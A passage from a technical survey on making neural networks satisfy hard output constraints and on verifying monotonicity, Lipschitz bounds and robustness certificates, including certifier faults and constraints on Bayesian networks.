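### More constraints than outputs, and curved limits

HardNet's guarantee does not apply when there are more inequalities than outputs. *CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removes this limit by searching through subsets of the inequalities. For each subset no larger than the number of outputs, it computes a point where those inequalities hold with equality. If many points qualify, a second trained network determines which one is used. CAffNet then discards any point that violates another inequality and returns the remaining point nearest to the raw output.

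The number of subsets to search grows quickly. A problem with five outputs, five inequalities and three equalities has 1,023 subsets when each equality is written as two inequalities. On 1,000 test problems of this size, Zhao and colleagues measured 1.3 seconds for CAffNet, 0.002 seconds for HardNet and 26 seconds for a conventional solver. CAffNet violated no constraints, while HardNet violated 99.98% of the equalities, although by 0.014 at most. A search that skips many of the subsets took 0.7 seconds with the same results.

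In a simulated robot task, CAffNet again had no violations and HardNet violated 2.6% of the constraints, but the cost of CAffNet's routes was almost twice as high. Part of the difference came from avoiding obstacles that the other robots hit. When Zhao and colleagues added the correction only after training, the robot got stuck near an obstacle.

Pinet finds the true nearest point in any convex set that it can split into two simpler sets, such as a plane and a box. It alternates between the two until the result converges. The sets can depend on the input and include curved limits, such as a maximum distance from a given point. The output satisfies the equalities wherever the procedure stops, but it satisfies the inequalities only to within a tolerance that shrinks with more iterations. Grontas and colleagues tested Pinet on problems with 1,000 variables, 500 equalities and 500 inequalities.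 After 50 epochs of training, it solved the vast majority to within 5% of the best objective and 0.001 of the constraints. DC3 fell far short of this after 1,000 epochs.

For constraints that aren't convex, *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) approximates each constraint by a linear one at the current output, takes a damped HardNet step and repeats. The violations provably shrink towards zero under conditions on the constraints' slopes and curvature. In a test of robot path planning with 500 steps per output, the average objective value was 1.4% above the optimum, compared with 13.6% for DC3 and 24.8% for a penalty. But the largest error in the robot's equations of motion was 0.058, whereas DC3 satisfied them exactly. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints* (2025) describes a related method. On a problem with one equality, where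 the correction has an exact formula, its violation was over a million times smaller than with a penalty.

### The jump at the region's edge

None of these formulas mentions a region. The region enters through the limits, which are finite inside it and infinite outside. In effect, the network has a switch:

$$F(x) = \begin{cases} P(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is in the region} \\ g(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

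This satisfies the rule exactly and adds almost no computation, but Balestriero and LeCun (2022) point out in *POLICE* that such a switch makes the output discontinuous at the region's edge.

In the example, the output jumps from 0.85 to 2.5 at $x = -0.3$ and drops from 2.5 to 1.15 just after $x = 0.3$. The original function had Lipschitz constant 0.5. After the switch, two inputs 0.001 apart on either side of the right-hand edge have outputs about 1.35 apart, a slope of 1,350, and closer inputs give steeper slopes. The new function therefore has no Lipschitz constant, and a certified radius calculated from the original constant would be wrong near the edge. The drop on the right also violates monotonicity, though the jump on the left does not.

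The jump occurs because the set of allowed outputs changes abruptly. *End-to-End Probabilistic Framework for Learning with Hard Constraints* (2025) notes that moving to the nearest point of a closed convex set never increases the distance between two outputs. Any Lipschitz bound therefore still holds if the same set applies to every input. Clipping a single output to a fixed interval also preserves monotonicity. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) gives the limits of a motor and the weights in an investment portfolio as examples of fixed sets.

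The one-input test by Min and Azizan has the same problem, even though a continuous function can satisfy all its rules. The output must be at least 0 at $x = -1$ and at most 0 for $x$ just above $-1$. If the raw network outputs 0.5 around this point, the layer keeps 0.5 at $-1$ but lowers the output to 0 just above it. The size of the jump equals the raw output's distance from zero. Training can make the jump small, because the target function is zero at $-1$, but removes it only if the raw output there is exactly zero.

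CAffNet's output can jump even when its limits vary smoothly. If two candidate points are equally near the raw output, a tiny change in the input can switch the result from one to the other.

### Two ways to avoid the jump

One remedy is to relax the limits gradually outside the region. Let $d(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to the region, and clip every output to the interval from

$$2.5 - L\,d(x) \quad\text{to}\quad 3 + L\,d(x).$$

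These are the McShane–Whitney limits again, with the region in place of the known points. If the raw network is $L$-Lipschitz, the clipped network is also $L$-Lipschitz and satisfies the output constraint inside the region.

A smaller $L$ makes the rule change the output over a wider range of inputs. With $L = 5$, the clipped output in the example differs from $g$ only between about $-0.67$ and $0.55$. With $L = 0.5$, which keeps the original Lipschitz constant, it differs everywhere to the left of 1.65.

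To preserve monotonicity as well, the lower limit stays at 2.5 for all $x \ge -0.3$, and the upper limit stays at 3 for all $x \le 0.3$. With $L = 0.5$, the output in the example is 2.5 from $x = -0.3$ until $x = 3$, where $g$ reaches that value. The rule covers a small region but changes the output far beyond it, because an increasing function that has reached 2.5 can't go back down. With several rules, the limits stay consistent as long as the rules pass the compatibility test described earlier.

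Mell, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Predictors for Enforcing Input-Output Specifications*, blend two predictors instead. For one region, their output is

$$F(x) = s(x)\,G_0(x) + (1 - s(x))\,G_1(x), \qquad s(x) = 1 - \exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{d(x)}{\sigma_1}\right)^{\sigma_2}\right].$$

Here $G_0$ is unrestricted and $G_1$ always gives an allowed output. Inside the region, $s$ is 0, so only $G_1$ contributes to the output. Far from the region, $s$ is close to 1, so the output comes almost entirely from $G_0$.

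Let $G_0$ be the example's $g$, let $G_1$ be $g$ clipped to the allowed interval everywhere, and set $\sigma_1 = 0.2$ and $\sigma_2 = 2$. At $x = 0.5$, the distance to the region is 0.2 and $s$ is 0.63, so the output is about $0.63 \times 1.25 + 0.37 \times 2.5 = 1.7$. The function is continuous, but its steepest slope is about 7.6, and the function still decreases to the right of the region. A larger $\sigma_1$ makes the blend more gradual and extends the rule's effect further from the region.

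With several regions, the method needs one predictor for each combination of rules that can apply at once. Ten regions need up to 1,024 predictors, although most combinations never occur in practice and the predictors can share layers. The allowed sets must be convex so that a weighted average of allowed outputs is also allowed. No two regions may touch only along their boundaries, to ensure continuity.

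Mell and colleagues tested the method on a simplified aircraft collision-avoidance system, which scores nine possible instructions to the pilot and issues the one with the highest score. Some instructions could lead to a position from which no later instruction prevents a collision, and the rule is that these must not get the highest score. When the previous instruction was "clear of conflict", an ordinary network broke this rule on 0.22% of inputs and chose the same instruction as the original system on 96.87%. The blended network never broke the rule and matched the original system on 96.69%. When the previous instruction was to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, the blended network reduced violations from 0.20% to zero and raised agreement with the original system from 93.89% to 94.78%. Enforcing the rule reduced agreement little or not at all, probably because the ordinary networks rarely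 broke it.

A rule about which score is highest doesn't define a convex set, so Mell and colleagues enforced a stricter convex version. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) works directly with rules about the order of the scores and uses a related collision-avoidance system as its main example.

### Making the network affine on the region

POLICE, the method of Balestriero and LeCun, changes the network itself. A ReLU network is affine, meaning linear plus a constant, wherever none of its units switches between active and inactive. If a unit's input has the same sign at every corner of a convex region, it has that sign throughout. The method therefore checks only the corners:

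1. Pass the corners through the first layer and find each unit's input at every corner.
2. Take the sign that at least half the corners share.
3. Shift the unit's bias just far enough that the remaining corners agree.
4. Pass the corners through the adjusted layer and repeat for the next one.

For instance, a unit with inputs 2, 1 and $-0.5$ at three corners gets a shift of 0.5. The shift applies to every input, inside and outside the region, and training adjusts the other parameters to compensate. The network stays continuous. In Balestriero and LeCun's tests, the procedure made each training step 1.4 to 6.6 times slower. After training, the shifts become part of the stored biases and add no computation.

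POLICE guarantees that the network is affine on the region, but not that its outputs satisfy the constraint there. If an affine function satisfies a linear inequality at the region's corners, it satisfies it on the whole region, so it is enough to penalise and check violations at a finite number of points. A box has $2^D$ corners for $D$ inputs, which is 256 for the eight clinical features of Yang and colleagues and over a million for 20 inputs.

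Constraining two regions causes a further problem, because if each unit has the same sign on both, the network is also affine on everything between them. *mPOLICE* (Ataei, Cheong and Butscher, 2025) gives each region its own pattern of signs, which requires changing the weights as well as the biases. Ataei and colleagues fitted a sine curve with a fixed value on one interval and an upper limit of $-0.5$ on another. Enforcement reduced the violation from 0.026 to 0.0008, but the error elsewhere rose from 0.0044 to 0.0072. It took 14 seconds, on top of 47 seconds of training. A small violation remained because they ran the penalty at the corners only until it reached a tolerance.

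### What the user has to supply

| Method | Region | Allowed outputs | What holds for every input in the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled penalty | Any that one can sample | Any with a measurable violation | Nothing |
| Switched clipping | A test for membership | An interval | The rule, with a jump at the edge |
| Clipping with relaxed limits | A distance to it | An interval | The rule, with the Lipschitz bound intact |
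| HardNet | Limits as functions of the input | Independent linear inequalities, no more than the outputs | The rule |
| CAffNet | Limits as functions of the input | Any number of linear inequalities | The rule |
| Pinet | Limits as functions of the input | Convex sets that split into simpler ones | The rule, to a tolerance |
| HardNet++ | Limits as functions of the input | Limits on differentiable functions of the output | The rule, to a tolerance and under conditions |
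| Safe predictors | A distance to it | A convex set and a map into it | The rule |
| POLICE | The corners of a convex region | Linear conditions, to check at the corners | That the network is affine |

None of the exact methods directly handles a rule that forbids a middle band of outputs. If a rule excludes outputs between 1 and 2.5, the nearest allowed value jumps from 1 to 2.5 as the raw output passes 1.75, so the corrected function can jump in the middle of the region as well as at its edge. The user can avoid this by choosing one side of the band before training, which turns the rule into an ordinary upper or lower limit. With a penalty, the user doesn't have to choose a side, but the gradient pushes each output towards the nearer one, so the network can end up above the band at some points and below it at others, and break the rule at points in between.

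## Checking a trained network for the property

A penalty does not guarantee the property between the sampled inputs, so the network needs checking after training. Tan adds that the violations remaining under a monotonicity penalty vary from input to input, which makes them hard to audit. A network with a guarantee by construction needs less checking, but errors in the code that computes the norms and compares the scores can still invalidate the guarantee.

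### What random testing misses

Suppose a network breaks its rule on one hundred-thousandth of the possible inputs. The chance that 10,000 random inputs all miss the violation is

$$(1 - 10^{-5})^{10{,}000} \approx 0.905,$$

so the test has only about a 10% chance of finding it. A 95% chance would take about 300,000 inputs.

A region where the network violates the property can span a wide part of each input's range and still fill a tiny share of the input space. With eight inputs, as in the clinical data of Yang and colleagues, a box that covers a quarter of each input's range fills 1/65,536 of the space. With 20 inputs, a box that covers half of each range fills about a millionth.

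A search that follows the gradient towards a violation works much better than random sampling. One violation is enough to show that the network lacks the property, but violations may exist even if the search finds none. Brau and colleagues point out that many defences against adversarial examples looked robust until somebody ran a better attack.

Plots can mislead too, as Xingchao Liu and colleagues show in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* with a network trained on the COMPAS reoffending data. Its score rose with each of the four monotone inputs when they varied one at a time from a real defendant's values. But a search over all four together found an input with lower values and a higher score.

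### Bounding the outputs over a region

Proving a rule about a region means computing limits that every output in the region must respect. The simplest method is interval bound propagation, which passes a range of values through the network in place of a single input. Take

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x-1), \qquad 0 \le x \le 2.$$

The first unit's output lies between 0 and 2. The second unit's input lies between $-1$ and 1, so its output lies between 0 and 1. The difference is therefore at least $0 - 1 = -1$ and at most $2 - 0 = 2$.

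The true range is 0 to 1, because $f$ rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. The calculated range is wider because the calculation doesn't account for both units receiving the same $x$. The first unit reaches 2 only at $x = 2$, where the second outputs 1, not 0. The calculation proves that the network obeys a rule allowing outputs from $-1$ to 2. The network also obeys an upper limit of 1.5, but the calculation can't show this, so a correct verifier relying on it has to return "unknown".

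Cutting the region into pieces of width 0.1 shrinks the computed range to between 0 and 1.1. This takes 20 pieces for one input, but over 25 billion for eight inputs.

A zonotope records how the units' outputs depend on shared variables. Here the input is $x = 1 + e$, with $e$ between $-1$ and 1. The first unit outputs exactly $1 + e$. The second outputs $\text{ReLU}(e)$, which is always within ¼ of $e/2 + ¼$. The first output minus the second is therefore within ¼ of $¾ + e/2$, so it lies between 0 and 1.5.

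Linear bounds do better still. In this region,

$$\alpha(x-1) \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(x-1) \;\le\; \tfrac{x}{2}$$

for any $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. Subtracting from the first unit's output, which is $x$, gives

$$\tfrac{x}{2} \;\le\; f(x) \;\le\; x - \alpha(x-1).$$

The left side is never below 0. The right side is at most $2 - \alpha$, which gives an upper limit of 2 at $\alpha = 0$ and the exact limit of 1 at $\alpha = 1$. Verifiers tune such slopes by gradient ascent, separately for each unit.

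In larger networks, a gap usually remains even with the best slopes. Verifiers then use branch and bound. They pick a unit whose input could have either sign and treat the two signs as separate cases, so that the unit is linear in each. With $k$ undecided units there can be $2^k$ cases, but a verifier drops a case as soon as its bounds prove the rule there. A complete verifier continues until it finds a proof or a counterexample. Brau and colleagues note that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, and every known complete method takes exponential time in the worst case.

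Most of this work is unnecessary if the network is monotone by construction. The example never decreases, so its values at the two ends, $f(0) = 0$ and $f(2) = 1$, give the exact range. A proved Lipschitz bound limits how much the output can change between test points. The slope here never exceeds 1, so evaluating the function at 21 points spaced 0.1 apart proves that the output stays between $-0.05$ and 1.05. The number of points grows exponentially with the number of inputs, as does the number of pieces when the region is cut up.

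### Searching over pairs or over slopes

To check monotonicity in one feature, a verifier looks for two inputs $x$ and $x'$ that differ only in that feature, with $x \le x'$ but $f(x) > f(x')$. It can do this with two copies of the network that share their weights, one for each input.

The verifier has to track how the copies depend on each other, for instance by writing $x' = x + d$ with $d \ge 0$. Bounding them separately can't prove monotonicity in the example, because even the exact range of 0 to 1 for each copy allows $f(x) - f(x')$ to be as large as 1. The second copy also doubles the number of undecided units, so the worst case grows from $2^k$ to $4^k$.

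To check a Lipschitz bound, the solver searches for a pair of inputs $x$ and $x'$ with $|f(x) - f(x')| > L\|x - x'\|$. If distance is the sum of the absolute changes in the input coordinates, or the largest of them, linear conditions can express this inequality exactly. Euclidean distance needs quadratic conditions, which are harder for most solvers.

The other approach uses one copy and looks for a negative derivative. In a ReLU network, the derivative depends only on which units are active. For a network with one hidden layer,

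$$f(x) = \sum_i a_i\,\text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_\ell} = \sum_i a_i\,w_{i\ell}\,z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if unit $i$ is active and 0 if it is not. An integer program chooses the input and the values of $z_i$ that make this sum as small as possible, under linear constraints that tie each $z_i$ to the sign of its unit's input. If the minimum is zero or more, the network is monotone in $x_\ell$.

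In the example, the derivative is $z_1 - z_2$. The second unit is active only when $x > 1$, where the first is active too, so the derivative is never $-1$ and its minimum is 0. Solvers usually begin by letting each $z_i$ take any value between 0 and 1. This gives a minimum of $-1/2$, at $x = 1$, so the solver has to branch before it can prove monotonicity.

Liu and colleagues consider monotonicity harder to verify than robustness because it concerns the whole input domain. Robustness concerns only the inputs near a given one, such as a photograph. Most units stay either active or inactive across those inputs, so the verifier has few cases to separate. It has many more when checking monotonicity, because nearly every unit can be active for some inputs in the domain and inactive for others.

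### Training until the check passes

Liu and colleagues build the check into training. They add a penalty on negative derivatives at 1,024 random inputs, redrawn at each step, and then run the integer program on the trained network. If the program can't rule out a negative derivative, they multiply the penalty's weight by ten and train again. The original penalty always left the smallest derivative slightly below zero, so they modified it with a small constant. Any proved lower bound of zero or more is enough, so the solver doesn't have to find the exact minimum of the derivative.

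The check took less than four seconds on a 48-core machine for a network with 100 units in its hidden layer. Depth is a much bigger obstacle than width, because the derivative of a deeper network contains a product of $z$ values for every path through the hidden layers, and three layers of 20 units have 8,000 paths. Liu and colleagues report that solvers fail on a network of that size within a time limit such as an hour.

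They therefore divide a deep network into blocks of two layers and check that each block is monotone. A chain of monotone functions is monotone, so a network that passes is monotone, but the check can reject a monotone network whose blocks are not all monotone. Penalising non-monotonicity in each block during training makes such rejections less likely. The largest network they used for COMPAS had three hidden layers and 23,112 parameters.

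Checking single layers would be even easier than checking blocks of two, but it would amount to requiring non-negative weights. The two-layer check allows negative weights. In one trained network that passed it, the product of the weights was negative along 42,972 of 100,000 paths from the monotone inputs to the output.

In *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020) use violations of monotonicity as training data. They write the network as a logical formula with linear arithmetic and use a solver to find counterexamples. Their networks had three layers of 12 or 16 units. After ordinary training, the solver found a counterexample for 55% of the test inputs on the fuel economy data, where the network had to be monotone in three features. On the heart disease data, with two monotone features, it found one for 99%.

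Finding the worst pair for one input of the fuel economy network took 48 minutes. Fixing one member of the pair and searching only for the other took seconds, so Sivaraman and colleagues did this for every training input. In regression, they gave the training input and its counterexamples the average of their predictions as a new target. In classification, they gave the counterexamples the training input's label. Retraining on these points reduced the number of test inputs with counterexamples by 62% on average. In some cases it removed all of them, but it does not guarantee that new inputs will have no counterexamples.

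Their guarantee comes from a correction at prediction time, called an envelope. It replaces the network's output with

$$f^u(x) = \max\{f(x') : x' \le x \text{ in the monotone inputs, and equal in the others}\}.$$

Raising a monotone input only adds candidates to this set, so the maximum can't fall. If a network predicts a price of 300,000 dollars for a three-room house and 280,000 for an otherwise identical four-room house, the envelope gives at least 300,000 for both. The search must cover all the monotone inputs jointly, because combining separate searches over each input can produce a function that isn't monotone.

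On the fuel economy data, retraining and the envelope together reduced the mean squared error from 9.33 to 8.81, although results varied by more than that between data splits. The main drawback is speed, because every prediction calls the solver, which takes seconds even for these tiny networks and longer for larger ones. The method of Liu and colleagues verifies the network only once, before it goes into use.

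### What verifiers of 2025 and 2026 can handle

An annual competition gives the best picture of current tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 30 benchmarks, which contain 3,618 problems. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit.

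The competition's networks range from a few hundred parameters to an image classifier with 138 million, and include vision transformers. Time limits average 20 minutes per problem for the largest classifier and about two minutes for small collision-avoidance networks. These are the problems teams attempt, and a tool that runs out of time on one scores zero for it. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines tuned linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. The runner-up, vibecheck, is a tool its developers built in two months with an AI coding agent.

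Checks of global properties are at a much earlier stage. The 2026 competition added a benchmark of 50 monotonicity problems on collision-avoidance networks, with an average time limit of 100 seconds. Such networks have five inputs and about 13,000 parameters, roughly a ten-thousandth as many as the largest classifier. The benchmark is available only in the VNN-LIB 2.0 format. One tool, PyRAT, handles such problems with zonotopes that track the relations between copies of the network.

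Because a false proof is a serious error, the scoring gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. One entrant, SobolBox, samples the network, optimises from the most promising points and reports that a property holds if the output range it has found contains no violation. This search can miss a violation, so the answers are unsound, though SobolBox's developer also describes them as high-confidence.

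### Lower estimates and upper bounds of a Lipschitz constant

A program that reports a network's "Lipschitz constant" may have computed either a lower estimate or an upper bound, and only an upper bound can support a certified radius.

The slope between any two inputs is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. Luo and colleagues describe a stronger version that uses gradient ascent to search for the input with the largest gradient norm. The search can still stop at a local maximum. For $f(x) = 2\,\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x-1)$, a search that starts at $x = 3$ finds a slope of 1 and stops there because the slope is constant nearby, although the true Lipschitz constant is 2.

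The product of the layers' spectral norms is guaranteed to be an upper bound only if none of the norms is underestimated, and the power method approaches each norm from below. For example, a matrix that keeps one direction at full length and multiplies another by 0.9 has norm 1. Starting midway between the two directions, the power method gives 0.951 at first and 0.990 after five steps. If ten layers each have this error, their product is 0.90, and every certified radius comes out 11% too large. A starting vector exactly along the second direction would give 0.9 at every step.

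Gram iteration approaches the norm from above. It repeatedly replaces the matrix with

$$M_{i+1} = M_i^\top M_i, \qquad \|M_0\| \le \|M_n\|_F^{1/2^n},$$

where $\|M\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries and is never smaller than the spectral norm. Each step squares the singular values, so the largest soon dominates. For the same matrix, the bound starts at 1.345 and reaches 1.00002 after five steps. Stopping early makes the bound looser but never invalid.

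### A certifier that approved non-robust predictions

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined the program that Leino and colleagues had published for GloRo. The program used the power method, so its design could not guarantee an upper bound. They also found three faults in the implementation.

- **Normalisation.** To avoid dividing by zero, the program added $10^{-9}$ to a vector's length before rescaling it. In layers with very small weights, this addition outweighed the length itself and made the norm come out too low.
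- **Tied scores.** When looking for the runner-up, the program excluded every class whose score equalled the highest, not just the winner. If all the scores were equal, it found no competitor and certified the prediction at any radius, although such an input lies exactly on a decision boundary.
- **Rounding.** For weights of about $10^{-38}$, the program computed a Lipschitz constant of 0, which also certifies everything.

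Tobler and colleagues exploited the normalisation fault by taking an ordinary network for handwritten digits and repeatedly halving the weights of one layer while doubling those of the next. With ReLU the two changes cancel, so the network still computed essentially the same function. The program then reported a certified robust accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58. Attacks within that radius changed the prediction for 8,682 of the test images the program had certified.

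Their replacement uses Gram iteration and exact fractions, and they proved the code correct with Dafny, a program verifier. On a normally trained digit network, it certified 95.74% of the test images, compared with 95.76% for the original program. The faults therefore made little difference on that network, and mattered mainly when someone had chosen the weights or inputs to exploit them. Computing the norms took 17 minutes for the digit network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network, after which each certificate took about 8 milliseconds.

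Even this proof assumes that the network calculates exactly, whereas real networks round the result of every operation. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) found false certificates from the verified program for all three of the program's original networks. These certificates had radii between about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ and $2 \times 10^{-6}$, far too small to matter in practice. At the standard radii, the search found no false certificate for any test image.

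Murray then altered the weights, adding a million to every unit in the last hidden layer and subtracting its effect at the output. This barely changes the function in exact arithmetic, but single-precision numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so rounding errors can exceed the gap between two scores. The altered digit network kept an accuracy of 98.33%, and the program still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of those certified images, Murray found an image within that radius that the network classified differently. On CIFAR-10, Murray found such counterexamples for 370 certified images, or 7.9% of them.

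A larger Lipschitz constant can't account for rounding error, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray requires the score gap to exceed $L\varepsilon$ plus a bound on the rounding error at every input within $\varepsilon$, where $L$ bounds how fast the gap can change. This reduced certified robust accuracy from 95.40% to 95.17% for the digit network and from 35.95% to 16.96% for CIFAR-10. Measuring the network's actual rounding errors in higher precision raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 27.52%. Murray also replaced the exact fractions with double-precision numbers and tracked the resulting error, which cut the CIFAR-10 norm computation to 20 seconds.

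Most of the leading verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, also assume exact arithmetic. A related problem arose in earlier editions of the competition, which accepted counterexamples that exceeded the input limits by a small tolerance. One tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both could count as correct. The 2026 competition tightened its rules for this reason.

### A checklist

1. Write down the rule, the box of inputs it covers and the distance measure. If the rule compares two free inputs, plan a search over pairs or derivatives.
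2. Attack the network before trying to prove anything. Start a gradient search from many inputs, including the edges of the box, and stop if it finds a violation.
3. For a region, try intervals first, then linear bounds, then branch and bound. Count "unknown" and a timeout as no proof.
4. For monotonicity in a deep network, check blocks of two layers if the whole network is too large. A failed block doesn't prove that the network breaks the rule.
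5. For a Lipschitz bound, report the steepest observed slope next to the proved bound. If the slope is larger, the code has an error.
6. Compute norms from above, using the weights in the form in which the network will run.
7. Give the certifying program tied scores, tiny weights and a ReLU network with one layer halved and the next doubled. The halving and doubling should leave its certificates almost unchanged.
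8. Include rounding in the bound, or state that the guarantee assumes exact arithmetic.
9. Repeat the checks after any retraining. In a Bayesian network, a check on one sampled network doesn't cover the others.

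## What a constraint means when the weights have a distribution

A Bayesian network contains many sampled networks, and some of them may obey a rule that others break. Saying that "the network" obeys the rule can then mean three different things:

- **Mean reading:** the posterior mean function obeys the rule.
- **Pointwise reading:** at each input, most of the probability falls on outputs that obey it.
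- **Whole-function reading:** most sampled networks obey it at every input at once.

Yang and colleagues use the pointwise reading. In their definition, a network ε-satisfies an output constraint if, at every input $x$ that the constraint covers,

$$\Pr_w\big(f_w(x) \in S(x)\big) \ge 1 - \varepsilon,$$

where $S(x)$ is the set of allowed outputs. They write this for the prior, but the same condition makes sense for the posterior. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, use the whole-function reading. For a region $T$ of inputs and a set $S$ of safe outputs, they define

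$$P_{\text{safe}} = \Pr_w\big(f_w(x) \in S \text{ for all } x \in T\big).$$

Here "for all $x$" has moved inside the probability.

The right reading of a constraint depends on how people use the network. Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, point out that decisions usually come from an average. Regression with squared error uses the posterior mean, and classification uses the class with the highest average probability. The mean reading fits both cases. The whole-function reading matters when someone samples one network and keeps using it, for instance to simulate a whole flight path. The pointwise reading suits someone who looks at the predicted distribution for a single patient.

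### Why good odds at each input are not enough

Suppose a rule covers 20 inputs, and 5% of the sampled networks break it at each one. The pointwise reading gives 95% in every case below, but the share of networks that obey the rule at all 20 inputs depends on how the failures overlap. If the same 5% fail every time, that share is 95%. If the failures are independent, it is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. If a different 5% fail at each input, it is zero, because 20 groups of 5% include every network.

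$P_{\text{safe}}$ cannot exceed the lowest pointwise probability. If each of $n$ inputs has a failure rate of at most $\varepsilon$, this guarantees only that $P_{\text{safe}} \ge 1 - n\varepsilon$, which is useless for a region with infinitely many inputs. A Lipschitz bound on the sampled networks makes a finite number of inputs sufficient. For example, suppose every sampled network is 1-Lipschitz and outputs must lie between 2.5 and 3 for $x$ from $-0.3$ to $0.3$. Each $x$ in the region is within 0.1 of $-0.2$, 0 or 0.2. If the output lies between 2.6 and 2.9 with probability 99% at each of those three inputs, at least 97% of the sampled networks satisfy the constraint on the whole region.

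The pointwise and whole-function readings agree when the tolerated failure probability $\varepsilon$ is 0, provided the sampled networks are continuous and the rule allows the same closed set of outputs throughout the region. The region contains a countable set of inputs that comes arbitrarily close to every point in it. The rule fails at each of these inputs with probability zero, so with probability one it holds at all of them at once, and continuity extends it to the remaining inputs.

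For monotonicity and Lipschitz bounds, the distribution of the output at each input is not enough information, because these properties depend on how the outputs at different inputs go together. Let $a$ and $b$ be independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and compare

$$f(x) = a \qquad \text{and} \qquad g(x) = a\cos x + b\sin x.$$

At every $x$, both outputs are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, so a plot of the two models would show identical error bars. But every sample of $f$ is a constant function, which is monotone and has Lipschitz constant 0. The samples of $g$ are waves, which are not monotone unless $a = b = 0$, and 61% have a Lipschitz constant above 1. Checking either property requires whole sampled functions, or at least pairs of outputs from the same sample.

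### What averaging preserves

If every sampled network is $L$-Lipschitz, the posterior mean function is too:

$$\big|\mathbb{E} f_w(x) - \mathbb{E} f_w(x')\big| \le \mathbb{E}\big|f_w(x) - f_w(x')\big| \le L\,\|x - x'\|.$$

If every sampled network is monotone, then $f_w(x) \le f_w(x')$ for every $w$ whenever $x \le x'$, and averaging both sides keeps the inequality.

Pointwise quantiles are also monotone or $L$-Lipschitz if every sampled network is. Let $q(x)$ be the smallest value $t$ such that at least a share $\alpha$ of the sampled networks have an output of at most $t$ at $x$. Suppose the networks are monotone and $x \le x'$. Every network whose output at $x'$ is at most $q(x')$ also has an output of at most $q(x')$ at $x$, so $q(x) \le q(x')$. If the networks are $L$-Lipschitz, each network's output at $x'$ is at most its output at $x$ plus $L\|x - x'\|$, so $q(x') \le q(x) + L\|x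 - x'\|$. The same bound holds with $x$ and $x'$ swapped, so $|q(x) - q(x')| \le L\|x - x'\|$.

These proofs hold for any distribution over the weights, including a finite set of 50 particles. They cover averages of scores or probabilities, but the fraction of sampled networks that predict a given class can violate the Lipschitz bound. If all the networks have nearly the same decision boundary, that fraction jumps from 0 to 1 over a tiny distance.

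The converse is false, as in the earlier one-weight model. If $f_w(x) = wx$ and $w$ is normal with mean 0.5 and variance 1, the mean function is increasing, but 31% of the sampled functions are decreasing. The mean function has Lipschitz constant 0.5, but 38% of the sampled functions have a Lipschitz constant above 1.

The mean can violate a monotonicity constraint even when a large majority of the samples satisfy it. If 95% of the lines have slope 1 and 5% have slope $-100$, the mean has slope $-4.05$.

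A finite Lipschitz constant for the mean says even less about the samples. Blaas and Roberts (2021), in *The Effect of Prior Lipschitz Continuity on the Adversarial Robustness*, show that the mean function of a network with $D$ layers and $k$-Lipschitz activations has a Lipschitz constant of at most

$$k^D \prod_{l=1}^{D} \mathbb{E}\,\|W_l\|.$$

This bound is finite with Gaussian weights, although no single $L$ holds for all the samples because the weights are unbounded. Blaas and Roberts state the result for any distribution over the weights, but multiplying the averages requires the layers to be independent. For example, if two linear layers have one weight each, and both weights always equal the same standard normal number $w$, the mean function has slope $\mathbb{E}[w^2] = 1$, but the formula gives only $(\mathbb{E}|w|)^2 \approx 0.64$. Layers are independent under the usual Gaussian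 prior and variational approximation, but generally not under the exact posterior.

### Misleading error bars

People often draw error bars as the mean plus or minus two standard deviations, and these curves can break a property that every sample has. Let $w$ be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let $x$ be positive. Every sample of $wx$ is monotone and 1-Lipschitz. The mean and the standard deviation are both $x/2$, so the lower curve is

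$$\frac{x}{2} - 2\cdot\frac{x}{2} = -\frac{x}{2},$$

which falls as $x$ rises and lies below every sample. The upper curve is $1.5x$, which is steeper than any sample. In general, if the samples are $L$-Lipschitz, these curves can be up to $\sqrt5\,L$ steep.

A reader could conclude from a plot like this that a monotone model is not monotone. Drawing quantiles avoids the problem. In the example, the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles are 0 and $x$, and each is monotone and 1-Lipschitz.

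### When averaging breaks an output constraint

Averaging preserves an output constraint if the allowed set is convex, as an interval is, but it can break other constraints. For example, if a constraint forbids outputs between 1 and 2.5, and half the sampled networks output 0.5 while the other half output 3, every sample satisfies the constraint but the mean, 1.75, violates it. A quantile would still satisfy it, because a quantile of values in a closed set also lies in that set. Here the median, as defined above, is 0.5.

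Rules that forbid predicting a particular class have the same weakness. Suppose an aircraft system must not output instruction B. Half the sampled networks give instructions A, B and C probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, and the other half give 0.05, 0.45 and 0.50. No sampled network outputs B, but the averages are 0.275, 0.45 and 0.275, so the Bayesian network outputs B. A rule that requires predicting one particular class still holds after averaging if every sampled network satisfies it, because the probability vectors that satisfy it form a convex set.

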